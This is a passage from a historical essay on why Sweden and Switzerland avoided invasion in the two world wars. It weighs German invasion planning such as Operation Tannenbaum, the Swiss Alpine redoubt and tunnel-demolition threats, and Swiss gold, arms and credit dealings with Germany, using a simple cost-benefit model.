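A year later Germany did study one. In March 1943 Hitler complained that Sweden obstructed him whenever it could and knew that he could do nothing about it. That year the German command asked Adolf von Schell, who commanded the 25th Panzer Division in Norway, to prepare in case the Allies landed in Scandinavia and entered Sweden, and the Swedes could not or would not stop them. He proposed a fast armoured attack through central Sweden, before the Swedish army could regroup, using only the troops already at hand.

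From August the high command moved those troops to Denmark, France and Russia. In December von Schell's superior in Norway concluded that an invasion with two reserve divisions would stall but that one with a full panzer corps might succeed. Swedish rearmament mattered because Germany was already short of troops, much as the Dutch army had counted for more in 1916 than its size would suggest. A German assessment of Swedish resistance assumed that 70% of Swedish officers leaned towards Nazism, possibly because Sweden used officers friendly to Germany as go-betweens. If German planners believed this, Sweden's efforts to calm them had made its army look weaker.

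### If Britain had held Norway

Germany would probably not have left Sweden alone if the Allies had taken and kept Norway in 1940. The ore had protected Sweden partly because Britain could not get to it. British troops at Narvik would have been a short railway journey from the mines, which Britain wanted to stop producing, and aircraft based in Norway could have attacked Luleå and the ore ships.

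This was a real danger. In April 1940 the Allies still planned to advance from Narvik to the mines, with two brigades along the railway to Luleå by the end of the month, and to send more troops from Trondheim into central and southern Sweden to meet a German counterattack. Even in May, the most senior official at the Foreign Office wrote that "the best thing that could happen would be a Swedish-German war".

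Germany had said it would counterattack if the Allies landed, and it would have needed a way to reach them. British sea power would have made it hard to supply a campaign in Norway by ship, so Swedish railways would have been very valuable as a route. Germany might first have demanded transit, as it did in April. But a Swedish refusal would have blocked its only good route to the Allied army, and agreement would have turned Sweden into a battlefield. In the earlier formula, V and p would both have risen, while U would have counted for less because the Allies could have cut off the ore anyway.

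However, British analysts thought that Germany would invade Sweden only as a last resort, because an invasion would give Britain a chance to seize the ore fields. If Sweden had been able to resist both sides, it might have served as a buffer, as the Netherlands did between Britain and Germany in 1914–18. Germany was also committed to its attack on France in May 1940, and once it held Lorraine it depended less on Swedish ore. If Sweden had got through that summer, its chances would have improved.

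But a buffer works only if both sides prefer to leave it alone, and Britain would not have let ten million tons of ore a year pass within reach of its troops. Britain would have pressed Sweden to stop the trade, and Germany would have attacked to prevent that. Germany's conquest of Norway therefore made Sweden safer, although it also exposed Sweden to three years of German demands.

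## The cost of invasion: Swiss defence in both wars

The army has usually received the credit for protecting Switzerland, whereas trade did more than the army to protect Sweden for most of the war. On 8 May 1945 General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander-in-chief, announced that the army had saved the country from war, occupation and deportation. The historian Maissen (2017) doubts this in *Weshalb blieb die Schweiz im Zweiten Weltkrieg verschont*, an essay on why Switzerland was spared. He thinks Hitler cared too little about Switzerland to attack it.

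The disagreement is about C, the cost of entry, which has three parts. Conquest is the fighting needed to beat the army. Occupation is the garrison afterwards, which may have to stay for years. Delay is the loss of what the same divisions could have done elsewhere in the meantime. A defender can also threaten to destroy what the invader hopes to capture. This lowers V, the gain from taking the territory, rather than raising C, but it can also deter an invasion.

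Deterrence theorists distinguish punishment, a threat to hurt the attacker in return, from denial, which convinces the attacker that it would fail or gain too little. In *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence*, a study of Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Switzerland and Romania, Nickels (2025) points out that small states without bomber fleets had to rely on denial.

Suppose that Swiss railways and factories are worth 10 to Germany, which already gets 6 of that by trading with an independent Switzerland. Conquest costs 2 and occupation 1, so invasion brings in 10 and costs 9, including the lost trade. If the Swiss have a 20% chance of wrecking everything valuable before the Germans reach it, the expected return falls to 8, which is less than the cost. A delay that costs Germany another 2, because it needs those divisions for another campaign, would also make invasion a loss, even if the Swiss destroy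 nothing. The fact that Germany stayed out does not by itself show whether the threat of destruction or the cost of delay deterred it.

### Between France and Germany, 1914–18

From late 1914, the trenches of the Western Front ran to the Swiss border. A German army could have crossed northern Switzerland to get behind the French fortress at Belfort, and a French army could have crossed it to enter southern Germany without fighting through Alsace.

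Schlieffen had rejected the southern route because the Swiss would have held him up, and the terrain was also bad for a large army. The long wooded ridges of the Jura run along most of the Franco-Swiss border, and few good roads cross them. A German army crossing Switzerland would have emerged a long way from Paris, and a French army going the other way would have had to cross the Rhine and then the Black Forest.

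Switzerland was also useful to Schlieffen as a barrier. In the historian Zuber's summary of the 1905 memorandum, the German right wing would keep turning the French flank until it pushed the French army into Switzerland. The Swiss would then have had to intern it, as they had about 87,000 French troops in 1871. Schlieffen's plan therefore worked best if Switzerland stayed neutral and guarded its border.

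On 31 July 1914, Moltke warned the Swiss army command by telegraph that a German attack in the west was imminent, according to *Border Occupation (Switzerland)* (Olsansky, 2021). Switzerland began to mobilise on 3 August and had about 238,000 men under arms that month. By 12 August it had placed most of them in and behind the Jura. Troops near the border were to delay an invader, and a reserve was to stop him at the fortified areas of Murten, which covered Bern, and Hauenstein, which covered the railway junction at Olten. The Swiss command thought a French attack more likely than a German one.

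The army soon sent most of these men home to work. About 60,000 were on duty in the spring of 1915 and only 38,000 in November 1916, yet neither side invaded. The number under arms on a given day was a poor guide to how much resistance an invader would face, because Switzerland could recall the rest within days.

An invader would also have had to fight a second army. The Swiss government instructed its general that after an attack the laws of neutrality would no longer apply and Switzerland would have all the rights of a belligerent, so it could ally with the invader's enemy. Before the war the Swiss chief of staff, Theophil Sprecher, had discussed possible alliances with his German and Austro-Hungarian counterparts, and in the second half of the war the Swiss held similar talks with the French.

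In early 1916 French strategists were drawing up Plan H, a march through Switzerland into Germany. 1914-1918-online reports this in its article on a scandal that broke at the time, when the Swiss public learned that two Swiss staff colonels had been passing intelligence bulletins to the German and Austro-Hungarian attachés. The French dropped the plan after Germany attacked Verdun that February, because the march would have caused delay and they needed their troops to defend Verdun.

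The scandal also gave France a chance to repair relations with the Swiss, and the first secret talks on military cooperation followed. Olsansky calls these later alliance talks Plan H, so the name seems to have referred first to an invasion and then to a plan to help the Swiss resist one.

The talks made pre-emption less attractive to France because, if Germany moved first, France could now expect an invitation and a Swiss army on its side. This reduced D, the harm from waiting. The fear of a German attack through Switzerland remained. In 1919 a Geneva newspaper claimed that Germany had planned in January 1917 to march through the Bernese Alps and come out behind Belfort, according to the press report *Switzerland's Peril*. A postwar newspaper story is weak evidence that such a plan existed, though it suggests what people on the French side had worried about. By refusing to plan with the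 Allies in 1939–40, the Dutch and Belgian governments gave up this way of reassuring them.

### Operation Tannenbaum

Guisan had made a similar arrangement with the French general staff before Germany attacked France. German troops found the papers at La Charité-sur-Loire in 1940, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit*. By then France had collapsed and could no longer help. The Swiss had deployed along the Limmat Line to stop a German attack from the north, but in June German tanks reached Pontarlier, opposite the weakly fortified western border.

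Hitler had expected Switzerland to yield to political pressure once the Axis surrounded it. Nickels writes that Hitler pressed his generals and the Italians to complete the encirclement before the armistice with France, but Italy failed to advance far enough, leaving a gap into unoccupied France. Hitler was also angry that Swiss pilots had shot down several German aircraft in early June. Around the time France signed the armistice, the General Staff, under pressure from Hitler, ordered Captain Otto-Wilhelm von Menges, an officer at army headquarters, to draft a plan of attack.

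Menges proposed surprise attacks from several directions to keep the Swiss army from retreating into the mountains and to capture the arms works at Solothurn and Oerlikon intact. He thought the Swiss might fight but would soon give in, and that they might even accept an ultimatum.

The planners revised the scheme several times, and by October they were calling it Operation Tannenbaum ("fir tree"). At one stage they wanted 21 German divisions, which the army high command cut to 11. About 15 Italian divisions would invade from the south, for a combined force of 300,000 to 500,000 men. By comparison, Germany had taken Denmark with two divisions and a motorised brigade. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, studied the border and found the Jura a poor place to attack, so he planned only a feint there, to draw the Swiss army forward and let other forces cut it off from behind.

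Germany and Italy would have divided Switzerland. The Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, proposed a border along the main chain of the Alps, which would have given Italy the cantons of Ticino, Valais and Graubünden. Germany would have taken the more populous north, where most of the industry was.

Hitler never ordered the invasion. That summer and autumn, Halder's staff were also occupied with the planned invasion of Britain, a possible attack on Gibraltar and the risk that the armistice with France would break down. Preparations for campaigns in the Balkans and the Soviet Union followed. Nickels judges that the danger of an imminent attack had passed by April 1941, though the plan formally remained in place until the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944.

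The German historian Stefan Schäfer gives more weight to the armistice. Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion* reports his argument that if France had fought on, Germany would have gone through Switzerland to reach the south of France and the Mediterranean quickly. The armistice removed Switzerland's value as a route. This explains June 1940 well, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because by Schäfer's own account the Germans approved the plan in October, when they no longer needed the route.

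### The redoubt

Swiss officers had been looking for a fallback position since the spring, and the fall of France changed their reasoning, according to staff papers quoted by Wegmueller (1994) in *Civil-military relations in low-intensity conflict*. Colonel Adolf Germann concluded on 22 June that the army could not withdraw into the Alps once fighting had begun, so enough of it would have to be there beforehand. In July Jakob Huber, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that Germany would spare Switzerland only if the German staff expected a long and difficult fight.

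Guisan adopted the plan on 12 July. He moved the bulk of the army to a redoubt in the Alps, anchored on fortresses at Saint-Maurice in the west, the Gotthard pass in the centre and Sargans in the east. Lighter forces stayed on the border and the plateau to slow an invader. On 25 July he called his senior officers to the Rütli meadow, where by tradition the Swiss confederation began, and told them that the army would resist unconditionally (Swiss Armed Forces, *Henri Guisan*, 2019). A month earlier Marcel Pilet-Golaz, the president, had confused many Swiss with a broadcast about adapting to new conditions in Europe.

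The redoubt left most of the people and industry on the plateau between the Jura and the Alps, where the Germans could have reached them in days. Lieutenant General Fritz Prisi, who commanded an army corps, complained that there was "no point defending mountains and glaciers" if the army handed over the plateau. He thought the scheme defended the army instead of the country. The British field marshal Bernard Montgomery later called the plan impracticable nonsense because the Germans could have terrorised the civilians on the plateau until the troops in the mountains lost heart.

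Whether these objections defeat the plan depends on what Germany wanted. The redoubt made the arms factories and the population easier to take, but it put the army in the right place if Germany's aim was the railways between Germany and Italy.

### Blowing up the tunnels

The two main rail tunnels were the Gotthard, on the direct line from northern Switzerland to Milan, and the Simplon, further west, which ends in Italy. Both tunnels mattered to Germany and Italy, which were allies with few rail routes between them. In June 1940 the Swiss staff's deputy chief for operations wrote that Switzerland had to tell the Axis early that it would wreck the Alpine routes so badly that nobody could restore them "within a foreseeable period".

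*The Swiss "War"*, a 1945 press account, describes the redoubt as a zone drawn around two vital tunnels, which the Swiss would blow up if anyone attacked. The Swiss also prepared their factories for destruction. According to the same account, the Brenner line through Austria was already overstrained and open to air attack, and the way round through France was long.

According to Wegmueller, a threat like this works only if the attacker sees that its losses would outweigh its gains and is nearly certain that the defender will carry the threat out. The threat to blow up the tunnels was more credible than the threat of a long siege, because soldiers already at the site could set off the charges in the first hours, before Germany could put pressure on the government. A siege would have required soldiers to hold out for months while their families were under German control.

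Other Swiss actions weakened the message. After the fall of France the army sent many of its men home, and Guisan forbade his pilots to fight even over Swiss territory, to avoid provoking Germany. The new fortresses took years to build. In December 1941 Guisan assured the government that foreign powers knew how well the railways were defended, but only the cavalry and four reinforced infantry regiments were on duty. In 1943 the government, short of money and materials, refused to count any fortification built in the redoubt as having lasting value.

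### Did the cost deter Germany?

The argument that the army saved Switzerland holds only if Germany wanted the country, considered how difficult an invasion would be, and decided against it for that reason.

The evidence that Germany wanted Switzerland is mixed. Hitler called it a pimple on the face of Europe, and the staff probably would not have kept revising Menges's draft without his outbursts. But he seems to have expected the country to fall to him eventually. Maissen compares Switzerland to Denmark, which kept its own government until 1943 because it cooperated. He considers Switzerland's position better, since Germany had to garrison Denmark to keep the British out of Scandinavia and had no such need in Switzerland. If he is right, Hitler wanted Switzerland at some point but had no pressing reason to take it in 1940, so even a modest deterrent could have put him off.

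German officers certainly took Swiss resistance into account. On 26 August 1940 Halder advised Hitler that "Switzerland is determined to resist an invasion with all its might", which Nickels says Halder meant as a deterrent. In September 1942 the German army's intelligence department for western Europe reported that the Swiss could offer serious resistance at the border and hold the redoubt for a lengthy period. This was two years after the planning, so the report shows only that the redoubt had impressed German staff officers by then.

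There is much less evidence that Hitler took the cost of invading Switzerland into account. He had a low opinion of Swiss officers, partly for antisemitic reasons. Nickels therefore concludes that the Swiss briefly deterred the German military leadership after the fall of France, but not Hitler. Nickels attributes the outcome more to relations between Hitler and his generals than to anything the Swiss did or announced.

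The hardest claim to establish is that the difficulty of an invasion deterred Hitler, since he never explained why he left Switzerland alone. Halder may have stressed Swiss resistance because he already wanted his divisions elsewhere. The redoubt also cannot explain why Germany did not invade in the first and most dangerous weeks. Menges began planning an invasion in late June, but the Swiss adopted the redoubt only on 12 July, when almost none of its new defences existed. Maissen thinks Switzerland would have been easy to defeat that summer, with 24 light tanks and about 90 modern fighters against an army that had just beaten France.

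One reply is that the competing campaigns only mattered because invading Switzerland would have required so many troops. If two divisions had been enough, as in Denmark, Germany could have taken Switzerland between other operations. The planners kept asking for eleven or more, partly because the country was mountainous and the Swiss looked likely to fight. So the Swiss army is a necessary part of the explanation, even if Hitler was mainly busy with other things.

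The reply is weaker for the autumn and winter of 1940–41. Germany had about a hundred divisions in France when the fighting there ended, and Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain indefinitely in September. He could have spared eleven divisions for Switzerland, although winter was a bad time to attack through mountains. He more likely held back because he saw little to gain. Germany was already buying Swiss arms and sending freight through the Alps, and it might have lost that traffic if it invaded, since the Swiss were threatening to destroy the tunnels.

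Nickels is more sceptical about the threat in 1943. That March, Guisan told Walter Schellenberg, a senior SS intelligence officer, that the army would destroy the Alpine railways if Germany invaded. Nickels doubts that this swayed Hitler, because Germany had other ways to move goods and the message may never have reached the leadership. The 1945 press account describes the other routes as less useful, but it was written for newspaper readers and explains Guisan's decision in 1940. If Germany could manage without the tunnels, it also had less reason to seize them, so the weakness of the threat in 1943 did not put Switzerland in much more danger.

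### Yugoslavia and the risk of a partisan war

Some writers credit the large number of Swiss citizens who kept rifles at home with deterring a German invasion. Nickels, following the historian Gerhard Weinberg, rejects this explanation because Yugoslavia posed a similar risk of partisan war and Germany invaded it anyway in April 1941.

This is a strong objection to the armed-citizen theory. German planners evidently did not treat the prospect of guerrillas as a reason to stay out, and the partisan war that later tied down their troops followed a campaign of only eleven days. They looked closely at what conquest would require but gave little thought to occupation.

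Yugoslavia is weaker evidence against the deterrent value of the tunnels. Germany urgently wanted to invade Yugoslavia because officers in Belgrade had overthrown a government that had just joined the Axis, and because Germany was about to attack neighbouring Greece. A large V can outweigh a cost that would have stopped a less urgent invasion. Yugoslavia also had no single asset whose destruction would have defeated the purpose of the attack, since Germany mainly wanted to remove the new government and secure its flank.

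The other countries in Nickels's study suggest that a threat to destroy what an invader would capture must also be clear and concern something the invader values. King Carol of Romania threatened through an intermediary to destroy his country's oil fields if the Axis invaded, but he sent other messages that contradicted this threat. The Swedish firm SKF completed a plan in April 1943 to wreck its ball-bearing works, but Sweden never announced it. Czechoslovakia could have threatened to blow up the Skoda arms works, but Nickels doubts this would have helped, because Hitler's main aim was to destroy the Czechoslovak state and he would have accepted the loss of the factory.

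### Other neutral armies in 1940

The armies below differed greatly in size, and the figures for mobilised strength are approximate.

| State | Army | What German planners expected | How long it fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 90,000 on paper, about 16,000 under arms | Difficult terrain and supply by sea, but little resistance if surprise succeeded | Two months, with Allied help |
| Belgium | Nearly 200,000 in 1939, about 600,000 by May 1940 | British and French armies would come to its aid, and could be trapped there | 18 days |
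| Netherlands | About 280,000 | Too weak to keep Allied troops out | Five days, longer in Zeeland |
| Switzerland | About 450,000 | In June, early surrender; by August, determined resistance | Not invaded |

Belgium had the largest army of the four, but Germany still invaded it because it was so valuable as a route. Norway had the smallest, but German officers worried more about the danger at sea than about its soldiers. Army size therefore predicts invasion poorly unless one also knows what the attacker stood to gain.

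The political scientists Dreyer and Jesse (2014), in *Swiss Neutrality Examined*, reach a similar conclusion from a list of neutral states since Napoleon's time. Fifteen entries are armed neutrals that a belligerent directly threatened, and twelve of those had their neutrality violated. They also cite Jack Levy's finding that an aggressor's interests and resolve predict the success of deterrence better than the defender's military strength.

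Their count probably understates how well armies protect neutral states. A neutral with a strong army may never be directly threatened, and so drop out of the comparison, while the states that powerful neighbours do threaten are often the ones those neighbours want most. Some of the coding is also doubtful. The list records a violation of Dutch neutrality in the same period as the German invasion of Belgium in 1914, although Germany left the Netherlands alone that year.

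## Usefulness to both sides: Swiss finance, transport and diplomacy

Switzerland's army never had to fight an invader, so the country may owe its survival as much to what it sold to the belligerents and did for them as to its defences. People who argue this usually say that Switzerland was useful to both sides. But from the fall of France in June 1940 until Allied troops reached the Swiss border in late August 1944, only Germany and Italy could have invaded, so Switzerland's usefulness to Britain could not have deterred an invasion.

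Switzerland's usefulness to Germany protected it only partly, because Germany could have kept some of the benefits after a conquest. It could have taken over a Swiss machine-tool factory and kept it running, as it did with factories in France. But services that depended on Swiss independence would have ended with an invasion. U, the value of a neutral's trade and services, therefore includes only what the invader itself receives and would lose by invading.

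Suppose that Swiss services are worth 10 a year to Germany and 8 to Britain. Of Germany's 10, 7 come from factories and railways that would soon run again under occupation, and 3 come from services that only a neutral country can provide. Switzerland's usefulness to the two sides adds up to 18, but Germany would lose only 3 a year by invading, apart from some temporary disruption.

### What an occupier would lose

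The most valuable of these services was the Swiss franc, which the Swiss National Bank would exchange for gold or other currencies. Germany could also pay in dollars until the summer of 1941, when Germany and the United States froze each other's assets. After that, the franc was the only currency with which the Axis could buy arms and materials across Europe. Sellers in Portugal or Romania accepted it because they trusted the Swiss National Bank to honour it. If Germany had controlled the bank, they would have had no more reason to accept francs than marks.

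A protecting power is a neutral that looks after one belligerent's citizens and interests in enemy territory. Its diplomats visit prisoner-of-war camps, pass on complaints and arrange exchanges of the wounded. Switzerland represented Britain and the United States in Germany, and Germany in both of those countries. By the later years of the Second World War, it represented about 35 states. Both belligerents have to admit these diplomats and trust their reports, so neither would have accepted ones who took orders from its enemy. If Germany had occupied Switzerland, it would have lost the diplomats who inspected the British and American camps that held German prisoners.

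VoxEU's column on the economics of neutrality argues that the belligerents had no easy substitute for Switzerland's work as a protecting power. That may be too strong, since Sweden was also a protecting power, and Switzerland had itself replaced the United States in representing British interests in Germany in December 1941. There is also little sign that Hitler cared about this work when he considered invading Switzerland.

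A neutral bank or holding company was useful for a similar reason. The German chemical group IG Farben controlled large factories in the United States through a Swiss company, IG Chemie. In the spring of 1940 the two companies formally cut their ties, so that the American factories would count as Swiss property if the United States entered the war. The Americans regarded the separation as camouflage and confiscated the factories. But the scheme would have been pointless if Switzerland had been under German rule.

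| Swiss service | Use to Germany | Use to the Allies | Under German occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs in exchange for gold | Paid for tungsten, oil and other imports | Paid for diplomacy and espionage | Lost, because foreign sellers would stop trusting the franc |
| Protecting-power work | Visits to German prisoners | Visits to Allied prisoners | Lost, though another neutral might replace it |
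| Banks and holding companies | Hid German ownership | Held deposits and securities | Lost |
| Alpine railways | Carried coal to Italy | Little | Kept if captured undamaged, but open to Allied bombing |
| Arms and machinery | Bought in large quantities | Bought mostly before June 1940, later smuggled | Mostly kept |
| Clearing credits | Paid for Swiss goods | None | Kept, since an occupier could impose them |

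### Francs for gold

Much of the evidence on these services comes from *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts Switzerland – Second World War. The Swiss parliament set up the commission in December 1996, during a dispute over gold and dormant bank accounts, and gave it access to company archives that had been closed to historians. It is usually called the Bergier Commission after its chairman, the historian Jean-François Bergier.

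Between 1940 and 1945 the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, sold gold worth 1,231 million francs to the Swiss National Bank and another 101 million to Swiss commercial banks. It also sent about 500 million to accounts that it and other central banks kept in Bern. Switzerland handled 77% of the Reichsbank's gold deliveries abroad, according to Swissinfo's report on the Commission's findings.

Germany spent some of the money on Portuguese tungsten, a metal used in machine tools and armour-piercing shells. The Reichsbank delivered gold to Bern in exchange for francs or Portuguese escudos, then used them to pay for the tungsten. The francs ended up with Portugal's central bank, which exchanged them for gold at the Swiss National Bank. Portugal thus acquired gold from a respectable seller, even though much of the gold reaching Bern came from Germany. Romania, which had oil, refused to sign any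 economic agreement with Germany unless it was paid in francs.

The Reichsbank had about two billion francs during the war and spent roughly half in Switzerland and half elsewhere. Fewer than 10% of Germany's international payments were in foreign currency, but these paid for goods that suppliers would not sell for marks. In January 1944 Emil Puhl, the Reichsbank's vice-president, called the Swiss transactions vitally important to the war.

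Invading Switzerland would have brought Germany more gold but made that gold harder to spend. Germany would not have gained very much, because the Swiss National Bank had moved a large part of its reserves overseas before the fighting reached western Europe. From June 1941 the United States blocked almost two-thirds of the bank's gold, and Germany could not have used it either.

As early as November 1940, Per Jacobsson, the chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, wrote to the Swiss National Bank that Puhl considered the convertible franc "a reason for leaving Switzerland free". This is the most direct evidence that a German official linked Swiss finance to Swiss independence, but it is second-hand, and Puhl was a banker with no authority to decide on an invasion.

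The Bergier Commission doubted that the Swiss bankers traded in gold to keep the country safe. When Ernst Weber, who chaired the National Bank's board, forwarded Jacobsson's letter to the government, he left out the point about deterrence and wrote about the needs of the Swiss economy. It was only after the war, especially while preparing for talks with the Allies in 1946, that the directors claimed to have kept Germany out. Even if the gold trade made Switzerland safer, that would not show that the bankers intended it to.

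The timing of the gold trade also limits how much it can explain about Switzerland's survival. The Swiss National Bank bought only 27 million francs' worth of gold from Germany between March and May 1940, and the trade reached a very large scale only in the last quarter of 1941, after the most dangerous months for Switzerland had passed. In 1940 German officials could at most have valued the franc for how they expected to use it later.

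### Coal, arms and credit

The Alpine railways became valuable to the Axis much sooner. Italy imported most of its coal, and three-quarters of it arrived by sea until Italy entered the war in June 1940. The British blockade then forced the coal onto the railways.

| Year | Coal carried through Switzerland to Italy (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports | Arms, ammunition and fuses exported to Germany (million francs) | The same to Britain (million francs) |
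|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.4 | 12% | – | – |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 35% | 34.6 | 28.2 |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 51% | 153.8 | 0.2 |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 48% | 174.4 | 0 |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 54% | 200.3 | 0 |
| 1944 | 2.5 | 62% | 43.2 | under 0.1 |

At the peak, about 40 trains a day crossed the Rhine at Basel. Germany sent its troops by other routes, so Switzerland never faced the demands for troop transit that Sweden did, and the only soldiers it officially carried were severely wounded. Its controls on freight were lax. It had no permit system for war material until October 1941, and officials systematically searched the coal wagons only once, in July 1941 after a British complaint, and found nothing.

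A tunnel is more like a factory than a currency, because a conqueror who captures it undamaged can keep using it. The Swiss tunnels' value as protection therefore depended on the threat to destroy them. The railway companies and other interests resisted the preparations, and the Swiss had only partly mined the tunnels by the summer of 1942. But the Germans seem to have believed from 1940 that the charges were in place, so they may have been deterred for two years by explosives that the Swiss had not yet installed.

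Swiss neutrality also protected the railway from Allied bombing. Allied aircraft often bombed the Brenner line through Austria, but ran no bombing campaign against the Gotthard line, which passed through a neutral country. If Germany had occupied Switzerland, the Gotthard line and the factories would have become targets too. This advantage was small in 1940, when few British bombers could reach so far, and much larger by 1943.

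In the spring of 1940 Swiss arms makers sold to both sides, and over the whole year the French and the British together bought more than Germany did. After the fall of France almost all the arms trade was with the Axis, though most Swiss firms did not get German orders until the end of 1940. Arms, ammunition and fuses made up about 14% of all Swiss exports from 1940 to 1944.

Swiss deliveries made up only about 1% of Germany's finished armaments and around 3% of its machine tools and aluminium, although they made up more than a tenth of its time-fuses. Some German officials called Swiss goods indispensable, but the Bergier Commission warns that these officials were often competing for resources and exaggerated.

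Germany paid for many of these purchases with clearing credits. Under the clearing agreement, the two countries offset their debts against each other instead of paying in gold or foreign currency. When Germany's purchases of goods and services exceeded its payments, the Swiss government covered the difference so that Swiss exporters were paid. It granted 150 million francs in the agreement of August 1940 and raised the limit to 850 million in July 1941. Germany's debt eventually reached 1,121 million.

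In his comparison of the neutral economies for VoxEU, Golson calculates that Germany owed Switzerland nearly 10.7% of Swiss GDP in 1945. Germany had largely paid off its debt to Sweden by then. Portugal lent on a larger scale than either, but to Britain, which owed it 28.6% of Portuguese GDP. Golson adds that a neutral's promises could help even when it did not keep them. Switzerland promised thousands of workers for German industry, but only 1,800 were allowed to go.

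The credits protected Switzerland less than their size suggests. By the end of the war, Germany had run up clearing debts of 33 billion Reichsmarks across Europe, and the Swiss share was only about 2%. Most of the rest was owed to occupied countries, which had no choice but to lend. The Swiss credits made peaceful trade more attractive, since Germany got the goods without a garrison, but Germany could also have forced a conquered Switzerland to lend.

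Switzerland granted the credits partly because it needed German coal and feared unemployment, and because exporters pressed the government for orders. In 1944 Jean Hotz, the official in charge of foreign trade, also justified the credits as a defence measure, claiming that without the 1941 agreement Switzerland would have had to spend about a billion francs more a year on keeping its army mobilised. He was defending a policy he had negotiated himself, so his figure should be treated with caution.

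In return, Germany let Switzerland send some goods of military value across occupied territory to Britain and the United States. Switzerland could serve the Allies partly because it had first made itself useful to Germany.

### Looted gold and refugees

This policy also harmed other people. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* (U.S. government, 1997) estimates that Germany confiscated about $580 million in central bank gold during the war, and that between $398 million and $414 million in German gold went to Switzerland, most of it looted from the central banks of occupied western Europe. This fits the Swiss figure of about 1.7 billion francs at the exchange rate of the time.

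Swiss bankers could have worked out that the gold was stolen. The Reichsbank began the war with gold worth roughly 1,100 million francs, including what it had taken from Austria and Czechoslovakia, but it sent far more than that to Switzerland. A Swiss newspaper discussed the theft of gold in August 1942, the Allies issued warnings in January 1943, and that summer the governor of the Bank of France told the Swiss about the Belgian gold. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), the Commission's interim report that year concluded that the bank's managers knew they were buying stolen gold.

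The SS delivered gold taken from Holocaust victims, including dental gold, to the Reichsbank. Nearly 120 kilograms of it, worth about 582,000 francs, went to Switzerland, a small part of the gold the Reichsbank sent there. The Bergier Commission traced the bars by their numbers and weights in the Reichsbank's ledgers. There is no evidence that the Swiss National Bank knew where these particular bars came from.

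Weber argued in 1943 that the gold standard obliged the bank to accept German gold. Gottlieb Bachmann, who headed the bank's supervisory council, replied that Sweden and the Netherlands had refused to buy gold during the First World War. The bank kept buying until the last months of the war. The Commission found that by 1943 defence and protecting the currency were no longer strong reasons to buy, and that the bank continued largely because stopping would have cast doubt on its earlier purchases.

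The legality of the purchases is disputed. According to Swissinfo, the Commission's studies found that Switzerland had violated neutrality by extending credit to Germany, trading in arms and looted gold, and failing to inspect trains. The final report gives a more qualified account of the gold. It states that neutrality neither required nor forbade the purchases, but that the laws of war did not allow Germany to confiscate private property, including the gold of privately owned central banks such as Belgium's.

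Swiss officials also turned away people fleeing the Nazis. In August 1942 they closed the border to most civilian refugees, and they did not accept persecution for being Jewish as grounds for political refugee status. According to Swissinfo's *Probe lays bare Swiss wartime role*, the Commission counted at least 24,000 people refused at the border, most of them Jews. The Nazi hunter Serge Klarsfeld puts the number of Jews refused below 5,000. Switzerland gave sanctuary to some 300,000 people, but that total includes interned soldiers and others who stayed only briefly.

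Bergier called the refugee policy "excessively restrictive and uselessly so", and said that officials had turned people away while knowing what awaited them. By his account, the country did not need the policy to survive. The Swiss National Bank also refused, from April 1942 to November 1943, to buy dollars that American Jewish organisations wanted to exchange for francs to help refugees.

### Allied pressure and the bombing of Schaffhausen

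The Allies could not invade Switzerland before the autumn of 1944, but they could cut off its overseas supplies. They blacklisted firms that traded with Germany, froze Swiss assets in the United States and decided which cargoes could pass through the blockade. In the autumn of 1943 they blacklisted Sulzer, a large engineering company that would not promise to stop supplying the Axis.

Allied pressure helped the Swiss government in its dealings with Germany, because from 1943 its negotiators could tell Berlin that the Allies would not let them concede more. That summer Switzerland began to restrict its exports to Germany, especially of arms.

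The Allies also had reasons not to push Switzerland too hard. Dreyer and Jesse report that by late 1944 British agents had smuggled out goods worth about £1.8 million, including the jewel bearings used in fuses and aircraft instruments. Both Britain and the United States used the country for espionage, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, based in Geneva, helped their prisoners. In January 1945 Joseph Grew, the second-ranking official at the American State Department, advised against putting too much pressure on Switzerland for purely economic ends. He mentioned the benefits of its neutrality and its possible usefulness in rebuilding Europe.

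Being useful did not protect Switzerland from accidents. On 1 April 1944 lost American bombers attacked Schaffhausen, a Swiss town north of the Rhine, and killed 40 people. Some Swiss suspected the raid was punishment for the town's exports to Germany, but the evidence points to bad weather and poor navigation. The United States apologised and paid compensation.

Allied armies reached the Swiss border in late August 1944, and for the first time since 1940 both sides could have invaded Switzerland. That October Stalin reportedly suggested that the Western Allies march through the country to get round the Siegfried Line, the fortifications along Germany's western border. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Switzerland and little to lose if it became a battlefield.

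Churchill, by now prime minister, disagreed. In a minute to his foreign secretary of 3 December 1944, later printed in his memoirs, he called Switzerland "the sole international force linking the hideously sundered nations and ourselves". He thought it did not matter whether Switzerland had given the Germans too many commercial advantages to stay alive. He also praised it as a democracy that had defended its freedom in its mountains.

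This is good evidence that diplomatic and humanitarian services could win a neutral state a powerful defender, but weaker evidence that those services prevented an invasion. The Western Allies had little need of the Swiss route, because they already held most of France and an army crossing Switzerland would have had to cross the Jura and then the Rhine. Five years earlier, Churchill had been ready to ignore Norway's neutrality when he thought that closing the ore route might seriously harm Germany.

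In February 1945 an Allied delegation arrived in Bern, and Switzerland gave way on most points. It froze German assets, cut trade with Germany to a minimum and agreed to limit its gold purchases. By March it had stopped the coal trains to Italy.

### Army or economic service?

Dreyer and Jesse attribute Switzerland's success to an armed deterrent rooted in its culture, nearly two centuries of international recognition, and its neutrality being a collective good that served every belligerent. Recognition cannot have been decisive, because Belgium had it too and was still invaded. The collective good argument also has a weakness, since a state that destroys a shared benefit loses only its own share. If Germany had invaded Switzerland, it would have ignored Britain's loss or even welcomed it.

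Being useful to Britain could still help Switzerland indirectly. Overseas supplies made Switzerland less dependent on Germany, and Britain had more reason to let them through while it was getting something in return. Switzerland's work as a protecting power was valuable to Germany only because the British also trusted the Swiss. A neutral that connects two enemies loses its value to one if the other takes it over. But the benefit Britain got from ordinary Swiss exports gave Germany no reason not to invade.

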